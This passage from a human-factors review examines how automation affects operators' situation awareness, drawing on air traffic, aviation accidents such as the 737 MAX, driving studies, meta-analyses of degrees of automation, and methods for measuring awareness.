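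Lundberg and Johansson's levels describe what a decision is about, while Rasmussen's describe how the operator reaches it. The tower controller who saw at once that an aircraft was ready to land made a decision about a frame, apparently by applying a familiar pattern. The operators at Three Mile Island also had to decide on a frame, that is, what kind of situation they were in, but they had to reason about water, pressure and valves to do so.

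The two schemes therefore differ on what an operator needs to know. In Lundberg and Johansson's scheme, a decision about congestion requires information about congestion. In Rasmussen's, what the operator needs also depends on whether the case is routine. On an ordinary afternoon, the drone operator can treat red as a sign and follow a rule such as "if the district turns red, set the limit to 80 per cent". Once she doubts the map, she needs to understand how drones, heights and capacity combine to produce the colour. A beginner who has not learned the rule may need that understanding from the start. It seems best to use Lundberg and Johansson's scheme to decide what the information should be about, and Rasmussen's to decide how much explanation to include.

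Rasmussen and Vicente draw a design principle from this and repeat it in *Ecological Interface Design*. An interface should support all three levels without forcing the operator to work at a higher one than the task requires. The screen of 200 dots breaks this principle by turning a routine check into a calculation. But a display that shows only signs works only for situations that somebody foresaw. The Three Mile Island operators had to stop searching for a rule that didn't exist, which Rasmussen notes is hard to do.

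*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to machines and sorts automation failures into four classes. In a basic failure, a part such as a sensor or motor breaks, which the paper compares to a human slip at the skill level. In a design-induced failure, the automation does what its designers programmed, but in circumstances they did not foresee, like a person applying the wrong rule. In a coordination failure, the automation and the people work badly together, for instance because the automation uses information that the people cannot see. In a systemic failure, several automated functions interact badly with each other or with the people.

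The main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a system called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. It did so whenever a sensor reported that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, the autopilot was off, and the wing flaps were fully retracted. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed, the sensor wrongly reported from the start that the nose was too high. The reading was in effect a sign that triggered the system's rule.

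Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching the same reading could have treated it as a symbol and concluded that the sensor was faulty, because an aircraft about to stall would not be accelerating and climbing normally. But the pilots' instruments did not show the angle of attack. The faulty sensor also affected the captain's speed and height readings and set off several other warnings, so the pilots already had multiple problems to diagnose when MCAS activated. The missing fact was at level 1 on Lundberg and Johansson's scale, since it was a single sensor reading. But to use it, the pilots would have needed to work at Rasmussen's highest level, with some knowledge of what the system did with the reading.

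Many of today's AI systems can reason through unfamiliar problems, so an operator who supervises one may have to judge its reasoning as well as its rules. The 2024 paper's description of automation is too narrow for these systems. It describes automation in terms of only the skill and rule levels, on the grounds that AI was not really aware of its context or goals.

### Listing what the operator needs to know

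Neither scheme produces a list of the facts an operator needs for a particular job. The standard way to get one is goal-directed task analysis. As Endsley describes it in *Determining SA requirements*, the analyst identifies the operator's goals, then the decisions she must make to achieve them, and then the information she needs for each decision.

*Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) lists the goals, subgoals, decisions and information requirements of controllers who handle aircraft between airports. Eight experienced controllers helped to draw up the list, and quality assurance specialists at the Atlanta control centre helped to review it. Researchers later did a similar analysis for airline pilots, partly to study what pilots and controllers each need to know when they negotiate a new route.

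For the drone operator, a small part of such an analysis might look like this:

- **Goal:** keep drone traffic over the city safe and moving.
- **Subgoal:** prevent congestion in each district.
- **Decision:** should the automation refuse take-offs here?
- **Information needed:** the number of drones at each height now, the number expected in the next ten minutes, the capacity of each height in the present wind, and any flights with priority, such as medical deliveries.

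Starting from goals makes it easier to notice missing information. A designer who started from the available data would probably display the position of every drone, but might never ask whether the operator knows the capacity of each height.

One weakness of the method follows from Rasmussen's account of skill. He observes that people can usually report the rules they use, but cannot describe what information they rely on when they act without conscious attention. Experts may therefore leave out the cues they use most fluently. Recordings of where they look could reveal some of these missing cues.

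Another objection, from Lundberg, is that people may know for certain only in hindsight which information was critical, so a list that analysts draw up beforehand tends to cover what is regular and expected. If analysts had interviewed the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident, their list would probably have reflected the accidents in the operators' procedures. This is a good reason to add to such lists after accidents and near misses, but the lists are still useful because most decisions are about situations that somebody has met before.

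### Urgency in air, sea and rail traffic

The time available also affects what an operator needs to know. In Lundberg and colleagues' comparison of air, ship and train traffic, the operator in each episode discovered a problem late, but the consequences of the delay differed.

In the air traffic episode, two aircraft were on course to come closer than the rules allow, which in this airspace means within both 1,000 feet vertically and five nautical miles horizontally. A conflict display had shown the problem for four or five minutes while the controller dealt with a request from another aircraft. The controller noticed just in time to keep the two aircraft apart. At that point, it was most useful to know which change of course would work and how soon the aircraft had to make it.

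The ship in the second episode had missed a turn and was heading for shallow water. The danger again grew with every minute, but the officer on shore could not give the ship orders, because vessel traffic services in Sweden give information and advice and the ship's master remains responsible for its safety. The officer therefore had to contact the ship and find out what its crew thought they were doing before suggesting a way out. This episode took much longer than the other two and involved more interpretation.

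In the third episode, the train had stopped at the red signal, so waiting did not make it less safe. The controller had to check that it was safe to change the signal before dealing with the effects of the delay on other trains. A late discovery on the railway mainly causes delays, so the controller needs to know about the timetable.

The researchers note that the operators discovered the problems late and so had little or no room to set priorities. Trade-offs (level 4) were not central to any of the three episodes. Urgency may remove such decisions, along with the need for the awareness they require, but three episodes are too few to show this. The air and ship episodes show that urgency is only part of the explanation. Both operators were short of time, but they needed different information because one could give orders and the other could only advise.

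### Does the level settle what the operator needs?

The comparison suggests that the level of a decision narrows down what the operator must know but does not fully determine it. Even two decisions at the same level in the same job can require different facts. For example, an operator deciding where to put a geofence must know about buildings and flight paths, but deciding when to remove it requires knowing when the match ends.

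A single moment can also involve several levels. In the drone study, Lundberg and colleagues ran a planning scenario in their own simulator and logged each perception, decision and action. Two delivery services had crossing routes, and the operator had to prevent conflicts between them before the flights began. The log contains three decisions at 1 minute 33 seconds:

- The problem is one of conflicts between the services over their delivery hubs (level 6).
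- The aim is to have no such conflicts there (level 5).
- There are enough of them to justify stepping in (level 4).

These could be three decisions made at once or one decision that the researchers divided into three. Either way, the operator needed to know all of it. The simulator gave her no information at levels 4 to 6. It showed routes, drones and predicted conflicts, and she had to judge for herself how many conflicts were too many. A counter reading "12 conflicts" would have helped with the level 4 decision, but it would not have shown that the conflicts were between the two services.

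Designers cannot work out in advance what information every decision will require because, as Lundberg and Johansson point out, nobody can foresee every decision. When the drone researchers discussed their scenario with people experienced in air traffic control, the participants asked what would happen if an ambulance helicopter landed somewhere other than the hospital. If it landed in a park, an operator who normally sets limits for whole districts would suddenly need to know which drones were near that park.

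It would therefore be unwise to hide the lower levels from operators just because they usually make decisions at higher ones. But showing everything all the time can also lead operators to miss information, as when the air traffic controller overlooked a conflict that was on display for several minutes. The level of a decision is probably most useful for choosing what to show first, as long as the operator can quickly get from there to the levels above and below.

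### Awareness in people and in systems

Neville Stanton and colleagues look beyond what one operator needs to know and treat awareness as distributed across a whole system of people and equipment. They model it as a network that shows where each piece of information is and how it moves. On this view, the flight strip with "53" written on it is part of the tower's awareness of the coming take-off.

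Stanton and colleagues also argue that people in a system need compatible awareness, which need not be the same for everyone, so that each can do a different job without working against the others. In one of Lundberg's simulator runs, the controller told the pilot of an arriving jet that a light aircraft was nearby. The pilot was not responsible for keeping the two apart, but in real traffic the information could have made a sudden order to turn easier to understand.

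Endsley treats awareness as something that people have. Under her 1995 definition, a team's situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their job requires, so it isn't enough for information to be somewhere in the team. She defended her approach against its critics in a 2015 article, *Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings*. Her reply to the distributed view is essentially that displays and documents contain information, but nobody is aware of it until a person takes it in.

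The disagreement is partly about the word "awareness", since both sides accept that operators rely on displays and colleagues. It matters more when judging whether an operator was ready to make a decision. In the congestion example, the software had the number of drones at each height, but the operator saw only the combined figure. Mapping the whole system would show where the missing numbers were and how she could have got them. But since she was the one deciding whether to leave the limit alone, the software having those numbers did not make her well informed.

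## How automation weakens awareness

An operator who does a task by hand picks up much of what she needs to know while doing it. If software does the task, she can still find this information, but she has to look for it deliberately, and usually nothing goes wrong if she doesn't. An operator who has stopped following a process in this way is out of the loop.

Researchers have proposed four main causes of weakened awareness. The operator may look at the process less often, think less about what she sees because she did not make the choice, lose feedback such as the pull of a control column, or give her attention to other work. Some of these stop her noticing that something is wrong, and others stop her understanding what is wrong. Lecture slides hosted by NASA use this distinction to explain why people cope badly when automation fails. Noticing depends mainly on perception, the first of Endsley's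 three levels of awareness, and understanding depends mainly on comprehension, the second.

### Looking less often

People tend to check automation less once it has worked well for a long time, a tendency usually called complacency. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and controllers, traces it to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". MITRE's research review *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) opens with this definition.

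Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated the effect in 1993. Their participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while automation watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. Participants whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation changed in reliability every ten minutes caught about 82 per cent. When monitoring was their only task, people did well with either kind, so steady automation made people less watchful only when they also had other work to do.

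Complacency damages perception first. An operator who has not looked at a reading cannot interpret it or project it forward.

Checking the automation less often is not as clearly a mistake. Suppose a fault in some conflict-detection software becomes dangerous after two minutes, and a controller checks the software's work every five minutes. She will catch about 40 per cent of faults in time, however careful each check is. She could catch them all by checking every two minutes, but she would have to check something that hardly ever fails two and a half times as often, and each check takes her eyes off something else. Missing a fault doesn't by itself show that she was complacent. That depends on what else needed her attention and how bad the fault could be.

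This makes the problem hard to solve by improving the automation. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about the situation, and are less likely to be able to take over, as the system becomes more capable and reliable. For example, halving the number of faults also gives the operator less reason to look for the remaining ones.

### Letting the automation do the noticing

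A related problem is automation bias, in which operators rely on an automated cue instead of looking for evidence themselves. This leads to errors of omission, where an operator does nothing because no alert came, and errors of commission, where an operator follows incorrect advice.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. Students whose aid failed to announce a set of events responded to 59 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. Students with the aid also often followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

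A Northwest Airlines crew made an error of omission in 1987 when they took off from Detroit without setting the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the wings that give extra lift at low speed. The warning system that should have alerted them did not work, and they had not checked the setting themselves. Only one person on board survived. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) uses the accident as an example of a crew that relied on automation to tell them about a problem.

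Complacency and automation bias overlap, since a person who waits for an alert will look less often. But errors of commission can happen even when the operator is looking. A student who saw the correct instrument reading and followed the aid anyway gave the reading too little weight. This is a failure of understanding or judgement, so checking the instrument more often would not have helped.

### Accepting a choice that someone else made

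Operators who look often enough may still think less about what they see. Kaber and Endsley describe a "passive information processor" who watches what another person or a computer does and agrees or disagrees. Someone in direct control has to plan, compare options, choose one and carry it out. Both may scan the same displays, but only the person in control has to work out what the readings mean for the next move.

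The experiment that set out this problem most clearly is Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a navigation task that the researchers had automated with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. There were five arrangements:

- The participant did everything by hand.
- The system gave advice and the participant decided.
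- The system chose, but acted only if the participant agreed.
- The system chose and acted unless the participant objected.
- The system did everything.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to carry on without it. Those with poorer awareness took longer to make decisions, and people generally had better awareness when they had kept more control. A later comparison of many experiments scored a study −1 if every increase in automation made the result worse. This study scored −.84 for both awareness and post-failure performance.

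Participants in the automated conditions could report the basic facts about as well as those working by hand, but had a poorer understanding of what the facts meant for the task. A lapse in monitoring should have reduced their knowledge of the basic facts too, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing.

This fits the generation effect, a well-known finding that people remember a word better if they produce it themselves than if they only read it. A controller who chooses a new route has to compare it with others, and in rejecting one she learns that traffic is slow to the north. If she only approves a route, she may never consider the north. But the experiment showed only that poor awareness and slow decisions occurred together. Some of the delay may have come from lack of practice, which automation also causes.

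Endsley's next experiment, with David Kaber, did not reproduce the result. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. There were always too many, so the students had to choose which mattered most. Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways of dividing the work, from fully manual to fully automatic. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation stopped three times and the student took over for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student about the situation.

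The students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and chose for themselves and the computer only helped carry out their choices. This result supports keeping people involved in decisions, but the awareness results do not. In the fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation and had almost no relation to performance after a failure.

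The students also reported a higher workload with more automation, which suggests that automation did not simply free them to watch the screen. Perhaps they kept their awareness because the task was simple and everything was visible on one screen. Whatever the reason, taking away a person's choices does not always reduce her awareness.

### Losing the feel of the process

An operator also gets information through the controls. A pilot flying by hand may first notice ice on the aircraft because she has to keep pushing the column forward to hold altitude. When the autopilot is on, it applies that force for her, so she may not notice the change.

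Automation can hide a fault very effectively in this way. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot worked against the resulting pull to one side, and the crew did not see how much correction it was applying. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. (Kaber and Endsley use what is evidently the same accident as an example, but place it in 1989 and name the airline as Air China.)

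A missing cue weakens perception, but automation can also weaken understanding. A fault may look different when an autopilot is partly correcting it, so the pilot sees signs that do not match anything from her training.

Early laboratory work gave mixed results on whether manual control helps people notice changes. In the 1970s and early 1980s, people steering a simple moving display noticed a change in its behaviour faster than people who only watched. But pilots in a large-jet simulator noticed some deviations from the flight path faster when they were not flying, possibly because flying by hand kept them too busy.

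In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot faced two gradual faults, a failing engine and a build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The pilots, who believed they were judging the simulator's realism, called out anything unusual.

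| | Failing engine | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice, autopilot | 20.4 seconds | 77.7 seconds |
| Average time to notice, by hand | 20.8 seconds | 69.8 seconds |
| Most common first clue, autopilot | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20) | Movement of the control column (12 of 20) |
| Most common first clue, by hand | Rolling and turning of the aircraft (13 of 20) | Repeated need to trim the nose down (20 of 20) |

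Pilots noticed a failing engine just as quickly on autopilot as when flying by hand. A gauge showed the fault, and pilots on autopilot had more time to look at the gauges. No gauge showed the effect of ice, and pilots flying by hand noticed it about eight seconds sooner on average, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The control column in this simulator moved with the autopilot's inputs, as it does in most current aircraft, although some newer designs have controls that stay still. Thirteen pilots kept their hands on the column during the automated flight with ice, and on average they noticed the problem 23 seconds earlier than the other seven. Six of those seven noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two of the thirteen. The pilots chose whether to hold the column, so the more watchful ones may have been more likely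 to do so. But the difference is large, and pilots holding the column could plausibly feel a slow movement that they had not seen.

Hands-on control does not guarantee awareness. Two pilots flying by hand also noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues think the pilots had been pushing forward or trimming the nose down without realising it. Their skill had hidden the fault much as the autopilot did. This agrees with Rasmussen's observation that people cannot easily report what they do at the level of practised skill.

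Pilots who noticed the ice did not always understand what it meant. Only six pilots suggested icing as a possible cause. Others suspected a jammed control surface or shifted cargo.

### Using the freed attention for something else

Automation also lets an operator do other things, which is often why people buy it. A driver who no longer has to steer may watch the traffic more carefully or read her messages.

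*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in simulators and on roads. Adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, had little effect on how much else drivers did. They completed 112 per cent as many tasks on an in-car display as they did when driving manually. When the car also steered, they completed 261 per cent as many.

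Drivers whom the researchers asked or motivated to look for objects around them could be more aware of their surroundings with automation than without it, but drivers who took up other tasks were less aware. So for this cause of lost awareness, what the operator does matters at least as much as how much the machine does.

The later review *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. It covers cars that steer and control their speed but require the driver to watch the road at all times. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The studies showed no sign of publication bias on this point, so the result probably doesn't come from a tendency to publish only striking findings.

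The evidence on other tasks is weaker. In three simulator samples, drivers did considerably more of these tasks with the automation on (0.76 standard deviations). In seven samples from real roads, the average difference was small (0.11) and could have been due to chance. Simulators may exaggerate the problem because drivers in them are in no physical danger. But averages over all tasks can hide increases in the worrying ones. One of the road studies followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, they did not take up more tasks overall, but they were more likely to browse on their phones.

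Vasta and Biondi also found no overall difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving. In the 2014 review, self-rated workload was 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving and only 22.7 for highly automated driving. The two reviews covered different systems, and the earlier one relied on drivers' own ratings and mostly on simulators. Watching a car steer itself may be about as tiring as steering it. If so, it would be wrong to assume that these drivers have a lot of spare attention to redirect to the road.

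Gaze is indirect evidence of awareness, and a glance at a mirror may be more useful than another second looking straight ahead. Still, a driver who looks away for several seconds will miss whatever appears and disappears in that time. She may also be less able to project what comes next. When she looks up, she can see at once where the other cars are but has to watch them for a moment to tell which one is slowing down.

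### Does awareness fall as automation increases?

Individual experiments disagree, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers wanted to test whether more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

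Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks because the experiments used very different tasks and measures. For example, in a study comparing manual work, automated advice and full automation, the rank correlation is −1 if awareness falls with each increase in automation. It is −.82 if awareness is worse only under full automation and the other two arrangements tie. A study that finds no significant differences counts as 0. The researchers then averaged these correlations, giving each study equal weight.

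| Outcome | Studies | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with automation working | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance on return to manual | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −.24 |

The averages support the lumberjack effect, but the awareness results behind the −.29 average were mixed. Of the 11 studies, five found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two, including the experiment with coloured boxes, found that it rose.

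The figures measure how consistently awareness fell rather than how far. A slight but statistically clear loss counts as much as a total one, and a real loss counts as zero if the study had too few participants to detect it, which may have made the average too weak. On the other hand, Onnasch and colleagues treated some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, although a person can follow wrong advice while knowing the facts. They also tested only for a change in the direction they expected. If they had tested for a change in either direction, both the awareness result and the return-to-manual result would have fallen short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

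Most participants were students who had just learned the task. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but only three of their studies used experts. Researchers who work with nuclear control-room operators have since disputed that the pattern holds for those operators.

More automation often seems to reduce awareness, but not always. The evidence that it improves routine performance is considerably stronger. In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found no point below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks, which gives little support to the idea that some medium degree of automation is safe.

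### When automation starts choosing actions

They did think it was especially risky to move from automation that helps people understand a situation to automation that chooses what to do about it. Six of the 18 studies compared systems on either side of this boundary. In those six, the average correlation was +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance on return to manual.

Automation is likely to weaken awareness when it takes over decisions that would have made people study the situation. If software only shows an air traffic controller that two aircraft are in conflict, she still has to decide which aircraft to move and where. To choose well, she has to look at the traffic around both of them. If the software also picks the new route, that decision point disappears or shrinks to approving or rejecting the route. She can approve it without learning anything about the traffic.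 If she does, and the software fails ten minutes later, she will lack the knowledge she would have gained by choosing the route herself.

But only two of the six studies measured performance on return to manual control, so the figure of −.90 rests on their results of −.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both studies, and two of them, Onnasch and Manzey, also wrote the meta-analysis. The results may be right, but two studies from one research group are weak evidence for a general rule about where to stop automating.

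The evidence that awareness explains the boundary is weaker still. Three of the six studies measured awareness, and one found a loss while two found no effect. In the study with the worst possible score for return to manual control, awareness did not change with the degree of automation. Its measure of awareness may have missed something, or people may have done badly after the failure for another reason, such as lack of practice at making the choice.

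### When the highlighting fails

A more recent experiment suggests that handing over the earlier stages can be just as risky. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure Detection*, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants a simulated air traffic task with one or both of two aids. One aid highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close to each other, and left participants to solve the problem. The other solved conflicts automatically. The automation failed once for each participant. The last column of the table compares the number of people who missed the failure with the number who missed it in the group that had only the solving aid.

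| Highlighting | Automatic solving | Participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Failed | Comparison group |
| Worked | Failed | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Failed | Failed | 15 percentage points more |
| Failed | None | 42 percentage points more |

Participants with working highlighting also noticed the failure of the solving aid 23.6 seconds sooner than the comparison group. In air traffic control, that could be enough time to turn an aircraft. The highlighting showed them the conflict, so they could see that nothing was happening to resolve it.

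The last row is the most surprising. These participants missed the failure far more often than people whose automation solved the conflicts, even though they had the least automation of anyone in the experiment and still solved every conflict themselves. By the reasoning about choosing actions, they should have been well placed to notice a problem. Bowden and colleagues think the participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to tell them where to look, so an aircraft without a highlight looked safe.

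People did better when both aids failed than when they had only the highlighting and it failed. This is harder to explain, but those with both aids had no conflicts to solve by hand, so they may have had more time to look around the screen.

These participants had to notice a single missed conflict, whereas the meta-analysis measured how well people did a whole task after automation stopped, so both results can be true. A controller who chooses every new route herself is likely to know a lot about the aircraft involved. But if she thinks only about conflicts the software has highlighted, choosing routes won't help her learn about the pair of aircraft it missed.

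## Measuring awareness, and the dispute over trained operators

Experiments on automation disagree partly because researchers measure awareness in different ways. Bowden and colleagues counted missed conflicts, which shows whether people noticed a failure but not what else they knew at the time. A 2026 meta-review of 14 systematic reviews, covering at least 477 studies, found 38 tools for measuring awareness. The tools fall into four groups: factual questions, self-ratings, ratings by an observer, and recordings of eye, brain or heart activity.

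### Freezing the simulation

The best-known freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. Researchers stop a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank her screens, and ask 10 to 15 questions about what is there, what it means and what will happen next. They check her answers against the simulator's records or the judgement of experts. The recommended timing is at least three minutes before the first freeze, three to six minutes between freezes, and no more than two minutes for each freeze.

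A drawback of blanking the screens is that operators must recall information they could normally look up. If researchers hide a tower controller's flight strips and ask her for a planned take-off time, they count a wrong answer as poor awareness, although in real work she could just read the time off the strip.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected in 1995 that a question can remind people of something they were not thinking about. None of the 11 studies that tested for side effects found that freezing the simulation to ask questions harmed performance or raised workload. These results do not fully answer the objection, because a question could change what people think about without changing how well they perform.

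In a 2021 review, Endsley checked how often SAGAT detected differences in awareness that researchers had reason to expect, such as those between experts and beginners. It did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. These are good results, even considering that Endsley was reviewing her own technique and that studies in which a measure fails may be less likely to be published.

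### Asking during the task

With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay on and the task continues. The researcher asks one question at a time, when the operator signals that she is ready, and records how quickly and accurately she answers. A fast answer suggests that she knew the fact or knew exactly where to find it. Counting both as awareness suits the view that awareness is distributed across people and their equipment.

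SPAM lets operators postpone a question until they are less busy, so researchers learn least about busy moments, when awareness is most likely to suffer. A slow answer may also reflect a heavy workload rather than poor awareness. By Endsley's count, SPAM detected only 64 per cent of expected differences, and 6 of 15 studies found that the questions harmed performance or raised workload.

### Asking for the operator's own opinion

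Self-ratings are cheap and do not interrupt anything. The most common is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which the operator fills in after the task. In its short form, she rates the demands on her attention, the attention she had available (the supply), and her understanding of the situation. Her score is:

understanding − (demand − supply)

The formula mixes workload with awareness, so two controllers who know the same facts can get different scores. Suppose both rate their understanding and their supply of attention at 5 out of 7. One has a quiet sector and rates the demands at 2, so she scores 5 − (2 − 5) = 8. The other has a busy sector and rates them at 6, so she scores 5 − (6 − 5) = 4.

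An operator also can't rate what she doesn't know she has missed. The crew that took off from Detroit without setting the flaps might well have rated their awareness highly a minute earlier. Most comparisons have found no significant correlation between SART and factual probes, and people tend to rate their awareness higher when the task has gone well. Self-ratings are more useful as a measure of confidence, which matters because an operator who wrongly thinks she is up to date has no reason to check.

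### Recording the eyes and body

Eye trackers continuously record where an operator looks and for how long, so they can show when she stopped checking a display, which two or three simulation freezes might miss. But they can't show how she interpreted what she saw. The operators at Three Mile Island had looked at the water level and misunderstood it. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant, only four found a significant correlation.

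Brain and heart signals are less direct measures of awareness. All three studies that recorded electrical activity in the brain found that it correlated with scores on factual probes, and two of three found the same for heart rate. However, both signals also change with workload and stress, and neither can show which fact a person is missing.

### Matching the question to the decision

An awareness score means little unless the questions match the decision the operator faces. Two probes for the drone traffic operator might be:

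- **Physical object (level 1):** How high is drone 14 flying?
- **Frame (level 6):** Several drones are late. What do you think is causing this, and what would change your mind?

The first question matters if she is about to steer drone 14 past a crane, but hardly matters if she has to decide whether the navigation system has failed. She could know the height of every drone and still blame heavy traffic for delays that a fault was causing. Averaging her scores on the two questions would hide this, which is one reason to report them separately.

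Good high-level probes are harder to write. Asking an operator "Is this heavy traffic or a navigation fault?" may alert her to a possibility she had not considered. Sarter and Woods's objection is therefore especially serious for questions about frames. An open question avoids this problem, but then somebody has to judge whether the answer is right.

### Do higher scores go with better performance?

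If awareness matters for decisions, people with higher awareness scores should usually perform better. Endsley (2021) reviewed 243 studies and reported a mean correlation of .46 between objective measures of awareness and performance. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures, and found a mean correlation of only .26. Awareness is therefore associated with about 21 per cent of the variation in performance in Endsley's review and 7 per cent in the Bakdash analysis (the squares of the two correlations).

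The way results were selected may explain some of the gap. In a comment on Endsley's review, Bakdash and colleagues warned that selecting results by statistical significance can inflate an average. In a study with 20 participants, for example, a correlation has to reach about .44 to be significant, so averaging only the significant positive results from such studies would give at least .44, even if the true correlation was weak.

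They estimate that the correlation in an individual case could plausibly be anywhere from −.15 to .60, a wide range around their own average. More recently, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026) combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a "moderately" positive link between awareness and performance. Of the factors it examined, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness.

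Awareness may matter even if awareness scores correlate only weakly with performance. The probes may have covered the wrong things, or people may have understood a problem without having the skill to solve it. But when the correlation is weak, designers can't assume that a display that raises awareness scores will also improve performance.

### Is the concept circular?

In 2004 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel questioned whether "loss of situation awareness" explains anything. After an accident, investigators may infer from a crew's mistake that the crew had lost awareness, and then use the loss of awareness to explain the mistake. No evidence could contradict such an explanation. They thought it replaced one broad label with another, without describing what had gone on in anyone's mind.

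Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, by comparing what a person believes with the actual state of the world. A pilot can understand the situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck. They also argued that the concept helps people choose a remedy. An overloaded operator may need fewer tasks, while one who has time but doesn't know what is happening may need a better display.

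This reply works for an experiment with factual probes. If a controller thinks an aircraft is at 31,000 feet when it is at 33,000, she is wrong whether or not anything bad follows. The reply doesn't work for an accident report in which the only evidence of lost awareness is the accident.

### A test with licensed nuclear crews

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the lumberjack effect applied to professionals, because the 2014 meta-analysis behind it relied mainly on students. Their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, picked out the four studies in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Three of these measured awareness, and none found a significant effect. But one had only six participants and another only three for each degree of automation, so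 they could easily have missed a real effect.

Two years later, Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested eight three-person crews of licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole nuclear plant. The crews followed operating procedures with the help of a computer system. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures.

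Every scenario involved a relief valve that stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island. The crew spent about 30 minutes testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left its relief valve open, and the automated procedure could not continue because a condition for the next step was not met. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve. A new disturbance, such as a leak, then made the stuck valve more dangerous. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the problem again.

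The researchers measured awareness by asking operators after each scenario how important eight process parameters (measurements of the plant's state) had been. Operators scored well if they agreed with experts about which parameters mattered.

| Outcome | Expected effect of more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of which parameters mattered | Worse | Better |
| Response time and performance after the failure | Worse | No significant effect |
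| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Not part of the model | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Not part of the model | Worse |

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give statistics for what is evidently the same experiment, from 2002. They call the effect on awareness large, at 30 per cent of the variation, but that figure seems to come from a test for a steady trend across the four conditions. The overall test, F(3,63) = 2.68, gives an effect of about 11 per cent. The corresponding figures for the operators' own ratings are 41 per cent for cooperation and 20 per cent for out-of-the-loop problems. So the crews' complaints about the automation were a clearer result than the improvement in their awareness.

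### The objections and the answers

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including three of the four researchers who conducted the 2014 meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They argued that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, because a valve had broken but the procedure system had kept working. They expected more automation to leave a crew worse off when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. If it works properly, more of it might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

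Jamieson and Skraaning answered that automation depends on the equipment around it, and that operators have to cope when this equipment fails. Endsley, who otherwise sided with their critics, agreed with them on this point. Still, the kind of failure probably affects awareness. A procedure that stops at a step gives the crew a reason to look for the problem, while one that continued and recommended a wrong step would not.

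Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness measure because they thought the questionnaire partly tested general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that the operators answered the questionnaire at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened, so it could not show what they knew when the valve failed.

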